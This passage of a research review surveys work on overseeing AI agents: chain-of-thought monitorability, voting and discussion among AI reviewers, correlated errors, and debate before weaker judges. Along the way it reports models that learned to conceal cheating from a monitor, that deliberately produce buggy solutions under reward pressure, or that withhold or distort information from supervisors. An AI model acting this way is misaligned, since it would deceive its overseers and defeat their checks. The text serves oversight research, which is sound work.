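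In such cases, the remedy is to change what the model writes. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the training rewarded and added this description to the training prompts. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and some traces then contained an explicit statement of the aim ("We need to produce buggy solution").

Shorter reasoning traces tend to reveal less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and a combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on difficult science questions. They then trained it further, rewarding traces that made its output easier to predict, which recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

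Making traces longer does little by itself to help a monitor catch cheating. The same researchers started with a model that had learned to conceal its cheating so well that a monitor caught only 1.4% of it. Training the model to write informative traces raised the share caught to 37.4%. Rewarding it for longer traces instead, until they were about as long as the informative ones, raised the share to only 3.9%.

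A trace can mislead a reader even when the model needs it to answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics with the wrong traces attached, and the models' accuracy collapsed only on large problems. On smaller problems, a monitor could see a correct answer below a derivation that didn't lead to it.

### Better readers and further questions

Sometimes a reader has all the evidence and fails to use it. In a study of software vulnerabilities, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), AI jurors received the original code, the model's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. Their agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.16 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People with the same material agreed moderately well. A more skilled juror could close this gap,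 as could a critic whose only advantage is skill. More reasoning time can also help, as it did for Chu and Shen's reader of the 1,024-entry manual.

A reviewer can also question the model that produced the first output. If that model still has the record, its replies can add information, as the small compressor's replies did when He and colleagues allowed follow-up requests. If it has only its earlier verdict, its replies can add nothing about the case except information it has from other sources.

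The replies can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about bad habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four such habits in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. If 1% of models had a habit and always confessed to it, a confession would be true about 5% of the time at a false-confession rate of 20%, and about 29% of the time at a rate of 2.5%.

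## Discussion and voting among AI reviewers who share the same evidence

Developers can also put several AI reviewers on the same case and combine their views. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure. Each reviewer first answers alone, then receives the question again with the other reviewers' answers and writes a revised answer. After one or more of these rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", but "discussion" describes it better because no reviewer has to defend an assigned side and no separate judge decides.

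What the reviewers can learn depends on what they are given with the question. If they are given the full 200,000-token log, they can check one another's claims against it. If they are given only the word "suspicious", discussion adds no evidence unless one of them has side knowledge. Without such knowledge, the limit I(Y;T) applies to the whole group, however long they talk.

### What extra votes are worth

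When three reviewers look at the same clear photograph of a coin and each independently misread it 10% of the time, a majority vote raises accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, just as it did with separate photographs. If the reviewers are identical and always misread the same photographs, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one reviewer alone.

Suppose three AI reviewers look at the same photograph of a coin and vote on whether it shows heads or tails. Voting can correct a mistake that one of them makes in reading the photograph, but it adds no information beyond what the photograph shows. If glare on the coin makes heads look like tails, all three reviewers will probably get it wrong, and voting won't help.

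A standard formula covers the cases between full independence and identical mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, use it to limit how often a vote can go wrong. If the errors of N reviewers have correlation ρ, their votes are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth about 2.5, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6. (The formula describes how well averaging removes noise, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy.)

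All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The panel looks most trustworthy on these items because it is unanimous.

Unanimous mistakes also limit the accuracy of any method that picks one of the reviewers' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found open-ended questions in mathematics, code and science that all 67 models got wrong. Correlations between pairs of models understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. When the same science questions were multiple choice, at least one model nearly always got the answer right. But with so few options, one of 67 models may be right by luck, and a yes/no verdict on tampering has even fewer options. An overseer would also still have to know which model to believe.

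### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, which covered 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

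Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. Pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives each answer, also found more similar mistakes among more capable models. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are plausible, but it still misleads someone counting votes.

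Shared mistakes also affect how one model reviews another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was greatest for models from the same company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches could have a similar problem.

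The calculations about giving cases a second chance were optimistic because they assumed independent reviewers. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked its interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate, because some applicants suited the job badly and the models may have been right to agree about them.

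### Whether discussion improves on a vote

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. In their mathematical model, a reviewer's belief works like an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer. The reviewer answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer the group gave, including its own.

Suppose there are two possible answers and five reviewers, and each reviewer's urn starts with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so each reviewer is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five reviewers answer correctly. Adding a ball for each answer then takes an urn from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. Five right answers would raise the share to 73% and five wrong ones would lower it to 40%, but the possible gains and losses balance on average.

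The general theorem is that a reviewer's expected belief in the right answer, p, does not move:

E[pₜ | beliefs after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁.

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The theorem requires the reviewer's belief to equal the average belief of the reviewers whose answers it reads. Identical reviewers who all read one another meet this condition automatically.

Voting helps in this example. The majority of five independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time is right 68.3% of the time. If they first discuss the question for one round and then draw new answers from their enlarged urns, the majority is right 67.5% of the time. The average reviewer is no less accurate after the discussion, but the same random first-round answers have influenced all of them, so their errors are now correlated.

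Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

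The Qwen result for two rounds depends heavily on one benchmark. In simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the discussion 73.4%. Llama did worse with discussion even when arithmetic was excluded. A larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same with voting and with discussion on two benchmarks. In medicine, giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, put discussion slightly ahead of voting, at 84.2% to 82.4%.

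The theorem covers one rule for changing one's mind, whereas the data processing inequality holds for any rule. The reviewers in the model count answers without working out what the count implies about which answer is correct. In the urn example, a reviewer who knew that the five were independent and each right 60% of the time would adopt the majority's answer and be right 68.3% of the time. The model also leaves out the content of the arguments, and a reviewer who reads a valid proof has a better reason to switch than one who sees only an answer.

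In one experiment by Choi and colleagues, each Qwen copy adopted the previous round's majority answer with a probability of 30%. After five rounds, this raised average accuracy from about 71% to 75.8%, still slightly below the plain vote. In a second experiment, any copy that reached the right answer kept it from then on, and accuracy rose to 82.9%. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer, but the result indicates how often the right answer came up and the group failed to settle on it.

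Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful theoretical result. They showed that discussion beats a vote if reviewers treat one another's answers as evidence about a hidden concept, at least one reviewer starts with an answer that fits the true concept better than any other, and some further conditions hold. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile this result with the martingale theorem in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

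Yoa and colleagues conclude that reviewers should confer only when it is likely to help. In their method, a lead model answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities behind its answer show that it is unsure. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven answers and 74.8% for ordinary discussion. The method used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote. With GPT-4.1-mini, the method scored 74.2%, compared with 73.8% for both voting and discussion. The gains in accuracy over voting are small, so the saving in computation is the better reason to use the method.

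### Confidence, varied answers and training

Two papers from January 2026 aim to make discussion move towards the truth on average. One, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changes which answers the reviewers start with and how much weight each answer gets.

The first change is to draw ten answers instead of five and start the discussion with the five that differ most. The share of questions where at least one starting answer was right rose from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama 3.1-8B. The group still has to recognise the right answer, though, and this selection makes that harder in one respect. If seven of the ten answers agree, that agreement is useful evidence, and choosing five varied answers hides some of it.

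In the second change, reviewers state their confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers count for more. Suppose a reviewer's urn has 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for wrong ones, and the reviewer then reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If each right answer adds 0.8 of a ball and each wrong one adds 0.5, the share of right balls rises from 60% to 8.4/13.4, or 62.7%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises if the reviewers are identical, all read one another, and tend to be more confident when they are right.

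Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the researchers trained the reviewers to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence that others stated. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in training, Qwen scored 36.1% with both changes, 33.5% with a vote and 33.9% with ordinary discussion. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 76.9% with both changes, 76.4% with a vote and 72.7% with ordinary discussion.

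The comparison with voting isn't quite fair, because the improved discussion had extra training and more starting answers. A better comparison is with a model that had similar training and varied starting answers but no reward for confidence. That model scored 35.3% on the science questions and 75.2% on MMLU, so the confidence reward added 0.8 and 1.7 points, respectively.

Liu and colleagues concentrate on what a reviewer does after reading the other answers. They add a "private critique" to the urn model, meaning the reviewer's own assessment of the arguments. Suppose the urn again starts with 6 right balls out of 10. The five answers add 3 right balls on average, and the critique adds five more balls, of which 4 are right. The share of right balls is then

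(6 + 3 + 4)/(10 + 5 + 5) = 65%.

If the critique were right only 60% of the time, like the reviewer's original belief, it would add 3 right balls and the share of right balls would stay at 60%. A second round with the better critique raises the share by only another 2.5 points, because the urn is fuller and the critique has less of an advantage over the reviewer's improved belief. The reviewers' answers also become more alike as they read the same arguments, which makes voting less useful. This would explain why discussion often helps for a round or two and then starts to hurt.

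To improve the critique, Liu and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics problem several times. They then showed it two conflicting answers, usually its most common and second most common, and rewarded it for reaching the right one. With five copies of Qwen3-8B, this training raised the average accuracy of a vote without discussion from 54.2% to 56.7% across four mathematics benchmarks. It raised accuracy after one round of discussion from 53.6% to 61.6%. Discussion therefore went from 0.6 points below the vote to 4.9 points above it.

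This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because each copy could still check both answers against the original problem. Training a model to criticise verdicts about a log would be much less useful if the model never saw the log. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are easy to collect in mathematics but scarce for real misconduct by AI agents.

### Whether discussion loses the evidence

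So far the measure of success has been the final answer. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that discussion can keep the answers mostly right while their connection to the evidence weakens. Let E be the evidence and Oₜ the reviewers' outputs after round t. If the reviewers see the evidence only at the start, and each later round depends only on the one before, the outputs form a chain:

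E → O₀ → O₁ → O₂ → …

By the data processing inequality, I(E;Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E;Oₜ), so the outputs can't regain information about the evidence that an earlier round lost.

Shin tested 16 procedures, mainly with GPT-4o, on 300 scientific claims that came with passages from research abstracts. A support score measured how well the passages backed up the model's reasoning. To calculate it, a language model split each response into separate statements. Each statement was scored according to its similarity to the best-matching passage, or given zero if no passage implied it.

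A single model judged 58.8% of the claims correctly and had a support score of 0.349. With one form of discussion, accuracy fell to about 52%, or 88% of the single model's accuracy, and the support score fell by 43%. In another procedure, a questioner and a checker went back to the passages in every round, and the support score was 0.343, or 98% of the single model's score.

The theorem is correct for a closed discussion, but it covers fewer discussions than Shin suggests by calling it a bound on "standard" debate. In the procedures of Choi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, every reviewer receives the original question again in each round. If the question includes the evidence, reviewers see that evidence again in every round, and the chain no longer holds. Shin accepts that the bound does not cover such procedures.

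Shin also suggests that long private reasoning by a single model makes the problem worse, since each step adds another link to the chain. This is doubtful, because a model can usually refer to its prompt while it reasons.

The support score doesn't measure mutual information, as Shin acknowledges. When the procedure reduced each response to a short verdict, the score fell to 0.006, mostly because a verdict contains hardly any reasoning to support. The verdict may still contain most of what matters about the truth.

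The ranking also depends on the score used. FActScore, an established measure of factual accuracy, gave one form of discussion 0.59 and the single model 0.32, but Shin's score ranked the single model higher. Shin reasonably replies that a statement can be true without coming from the evidence provided. Human ratings didn't resolve the disagreement, because the raters agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance.

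One of Shin's comparisons suggests that how reviewers discuss matters more than whether they return to the evidence. A questioning procedure that never returned to the evidence had a support score of 0.308, or 88% of the original. Returning to the evidence raised that score by only 0.035, while the discussion that lost 43% scored 0.108 lower than the questioning procedure. Asking reviewers to examine claims instead of persuading one another may therefore prevent much of the loss, even if they can't return to the evidence.

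### Reviewers with different knowledge

Discussion has more to offer when one participant knows something that another doesn't. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives a formula for the possible gain from combining two models. Let K_A be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and let η measure how much the other model knows that is relevant and new to the first. (K_A is a score here and has nothing to do with side knowledge, K. The quantity η is closer to side knowledge, though it isn't measured in bits.) The gain is

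Δ = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A.

The better model's score, K_A, and the new knowledge, η, are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the combined score is the longest side. If K_A is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the combined score is √0.65 ≈ 0.806, a gain of only 0.006. If η is 0.6, the combined score is √1 = 1, a gain of 0.2. Six times as much new knowledge produces about 32 times the gain, so a second model that differs only slightly from the first may not be worth running.

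The formula relies on a linear model that represents each possible output as a point in space and scores it by how far it lies in one preferred direction. This leaves out the thresholds and combined requirements that real standards often have. Young also assumes that debate pools everything both models know and that the judge scores the result perfectly, so the formula gives the most that debate could add.

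If two models have the same knowledge, η is zero and so is the gain. The formula assumes that each model already finds the best answer its knowledge allows. Real models make random mistakes, so running the same model several times can still help. This is why a vote among five copies of one model did better than a single copy in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

Rivalry can also stop two models from pooling what they know. Young describes a game in which each model can either contribute its knowledge or play safe. Suppose their combined answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.8 if both play safe, and less than that if only one contributes. If each model also gets a private bonus of more than 0.2 for playing safe, the model that moves first will play safe, and so will the other. Their answer then scores only 0.8, although they had the knowledge to score 1.

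### Facts that never come up

Even models with no reason to withhold information often fail to pool what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 group decisions. In each one, the agents share some facts that favour a wrong option, and each agent also knows something the others don't. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

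In one task, four agents have to choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. The shared facts make East Town and West City look attractive. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The right choice is North Hill, but each private fact seems fairly harmless until someone combines it with another.

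Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. Human participants also did worse when they didn't start with all the facts. On three of the tasks, they were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of such experiments, which found that human groups spend much more time on facts everybody knows than on facts only one member knows.

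The agents' main difficulty was sharing what they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 was 3.7% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 17.3% accurate after ordinary discussion. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Gentler measures had mixed results. In tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, the agents chose correctly 23.3% of the time after ordinary discussion. Warning them that their information might differ raised this to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered it to 13.3%. Making one of the four agents a dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

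Discussion also helped larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents and by 0.6 with seven, although the tasks for larger groups were partly different.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly AI reviewers would do on ordinary cases. The shared facts in HiddenBench are misleading by design, and most of its tasks were selected automatically because GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and usually failed without all the facts. The results are more useful as a guide to how a group should exchange information. If several monitors each read part of a log, their developers shouldn't expect open conversation to bring out the important details.

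A fixed procedure worked much better, and it didn't require anyone to tell the agents which facts were missing. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%.

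Sharing everything is practical when each agent has only a few short facts. A monitor that has read 50,000 tokens of a log has to select what to pass on, without information about which details matter given what the other monitors read.

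## Debate and critique before a judge who knows less

Debate gives each side a reason to look for details that the other left out. Debaters can usually consult the record, unlike reviewers in a closed discussion, so they can tell the judge things about the case that are missing from the first output.

### What a transcript can add

Let M be the transcript of the debate. The most a judge can learn from the first output and the transcript together is

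I(Y;T,M) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;M|T).

The first term is the information the judge had before the debate, and the second is what the transcript adds. The second term depends on what the debaters know. It is zero if they have seen only the first output and have no side knowledge. If they have read the record, it can be as large as the information loss, I(Y;X|T), which was 0.469 bits for the coin verdict. Side knowledge can raise it further.

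Even debaters who know the truth may add nothing, as in Irving and colleagues' example of a coin flip that the judge never sees. However the coin landed, one debater claims heads and the other claims tails. If they are equally convincing, the transcript looks the same either way, so the judge learns nothing from it. The second term is positive only if something in the transcript depends on the truth. That might happen because a debater can show part of the record, or because false claims are harder to defend.

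In this example there is an *access gap*, because the debaters hold something the judge can't see. There is a *skill gap* if the judge sees everything but reasons worse than the debaters. A judge who has the record X and reasons perfectly would learn nothing from a transcript M that the debaters wrote from X alone, so I(Y;M|X) = 0. Across a skill gap, debate can therefore raise only usable information, by doing some of the reasoning the judge would have got wrong. An engineer who hasn't read the 200,000-token log, and would read it badly, faces both gaps. Most experiments create only one of these gaps, and success across one is weak evidence about the other.

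### Why an opponent brings things out

Economists have studied a similar problem with lobbyists, litigants and sellers. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when the decision-maker can verify what they disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one condition under which this is true: at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

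Two debaters with opposite goals can meet this condition. Suppose one is rewarded if the engineer clears the coding agent, and the other if the engineer condemns it. The first will quote any instruction from the user to rewrite the tests, and the second will quote any deletion of a check that kept failing. The small model that returned "suspicious" had no incentive to report either fact.

In a simplified version of the coin example that ignores the first verdict, a clear photograph exists half the time. A single debater, who wants the judge to answer "heads", shows the photograph if there is one and it shows heads, and otherwise stays silent. A naive judge who guesses at random after a silence is right 62.5% of the time overall. A sceptical judge notices that tails is twice as likely as heads after a silence, answers "tails", and is right 75% of the time overall.

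Now a second debater joins, who wants the answer "tails" and has the same photograph, if there is one. Whenever a photograph exists, one of the two will show it. The naive judge is now right 75% of the time, the same as the sceptical judge. The sceptical judge's accuracy hasn't changed, but this judge can now tell which verdicts are certain and which are pure guesses, so the information available rises from 0.31 to 0.5 bits.

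Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions in general. Competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for that knowledge and sophistication. This is a good argument for debate in AI oversight, because an engineer who doesn't know what a log might contain can't infer much from what a single reviewer leaves out.

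### When competition fails

Competition between two informed parties doesn't help the judge if both prefer silence. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model interested parties who can bargain over what a decision-maker will learn. If the bargaining fails, the decision-maker may get none, some or all of the information, depending on the setting. Two copies of one AI model might not need to bargain if they share a goal that the judge would oppose. Rauba and colleagues note that withholding or distorting information can be an agent's best strategy when its goals conflict with its supervisor's.

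Designers of debates try to prevent this by making one side's gain the other's loss, but that sets the debaters against each other only on the question the judge has to decide. If the question is whether the agent tampered with the tests, and the log also shows that it copied customer data, neither debater may have any reason to mention the data.

The argument also depends on the judge being able to check claims. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debate questions about an image before a judge that can't see it, and the researchers warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with invented descriptions. Even if the judge can check a claim, the argument containing it may be too long to follow, which is one of the problems recursive oversight schemes try to solve.

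### Judges who cannot see the text

Most early experiments on debate created an access gap by hiding a story from the judge. They used questions from QuALITY, a difficult reading-comprehension dataset. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns between people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

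Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debates were about science fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens, so judges could rarely guess an answer from general knowledge. Two debaters who could read the story each defended one of two answers. They could support their arguments with short quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. The quotations could reveal up to about 1.8% of the story per round. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round.

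Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies and revealed 61% as much of the story. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, the verdicts carried about 0.37 bits of information about the right answer after a debate and 0.17 after a consultancy. By the data processing inequality, the transcripts must have contained at least that much.

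In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled consultant might obscure it even better. The researchers therefore expect debate's advantage to grow as AI systems get better at arguing. They found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

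*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. But the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, which most models don't do, so the 74% probably understates how well people do with one honest adviser.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues obtained better results with AI debaters arguing about texts the judges could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, a study led by Kenton gave judges everything the debaters had, on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer from these results that some of the earlier gains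 came from finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge reason.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a more recent test with hidden texts, in which two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds invented for the test. A third copy, which had never seen the descriptions of the worlds, judged the debates and chose the dishonest side 1.9% of the time, compared with 18.6% for a judge with 8 billion parameters. These figures may overstate how much debate helped, because the test didn't measure how often the judges would have been right without one. In the published example, only the correct answer includes specific figures, which might have been enough for a judge to pick it without a debate.

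### Judges who see everything but reason worse

Elasky and colleagues studied a skill gap. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution. In a debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic, decided for itself whether to agree with the solution, and argued for its view. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for a position it believed to be false, so this was a fairer comparison than the consultancies with hidden stories.

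The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The table gives the results for the five pairings. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

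| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked (without critic, with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
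| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts. This is valuable if the verdicts serve as training rewards, because a model rewarded for wrong solutions will learn to produce more of them.

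One successful debate concerned a program for building a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one easy case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then tried a tree of three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. An ideal judge could have found the error without help, since the problem and the code contained everything needed.

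The best predictor of whether debate helped was how much better the critic was at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, this difference was roughly zero. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough. The judge also has to use the criticism. Both judges that failed to benefit checked less themselves when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them.

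Five pairings can't establish a general rule. The three that benefited were also the most capable, and in the other two the critic had no edge and the judge didn't check, so it is hard to know which mattered more. A further test supports the idea that the edge matters. The researchers gave the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B to a judge of the same size. Without a critic, this judge scored 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the smaller judge. With a critic, it scored 0.84, about the same as the smaller judge, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Developers who can use a judge as strong as the critic may not need much debate.

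The gain from debate also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests. In one case, the Qwen3.5-35B judge followed this instruction and invented a bug in a correct program, although both debaters had told it that the program worked. A simpler prompt raised the judge's score when there was no critic, which cut the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. The lower figure is probably the better estimate for this pairing.

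### One critique does most of the work

In all three pairings that benefited, Elasky and colleagues got practically the same results when the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. These verdicts agreed with those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time, at about a quarter to half the cost. The critic's independent check mattered more than the extra computation. On the programming problems, a second proposer who wrote and defended another solution didn't significantly help the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

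A correct objection doesn't help if the judge ignores it. In one debate between copies of gpt-oss-120B, the program under review was supposed to count the points needed to block off part of a grid. For n = 0, it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed to this input and gave the right answer, though it wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks, which wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. It accepted the program with 99% confidence, although tracing the code would have taken only a few steps.

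In this case, more rounds or a better critic might have made no difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend that before relying on debate, developers use a small set of cases with known answers to check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's claims. They also plan to try debates about the long logs that coding agents leave, where a critic could point the judge to the part most worth reading.

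Known answers can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate and 30% of the time when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faults in the tasks and their automatic tests. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test expected one day fewer. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, the judge accepted them, and the test counted this as a mistake. An automated review found at least one fault in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

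### People and AI models as judges

Elasky and colleagues used only AI models as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both AI models and people, with 507 human judges across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

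In the main debate experiment, the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it. In the consultancy experiment, where one model argued for one of the two statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. Because the judges started below 50%, random changes of mind would also have raised their accuracy somewhat. If 92 people guessed, their score would be at least as far from 50% as 57.6% is about one time in six. Results were better when the researchers combined the verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confident verdicts were also more often right. Across the judges who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared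 with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Among judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other tests, the researchers instructed half the judges to hold true beliefs and half to hold false ones. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% in these tests but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. These judges had to stay in character but also revise their views if the debate gave them good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two requirements.

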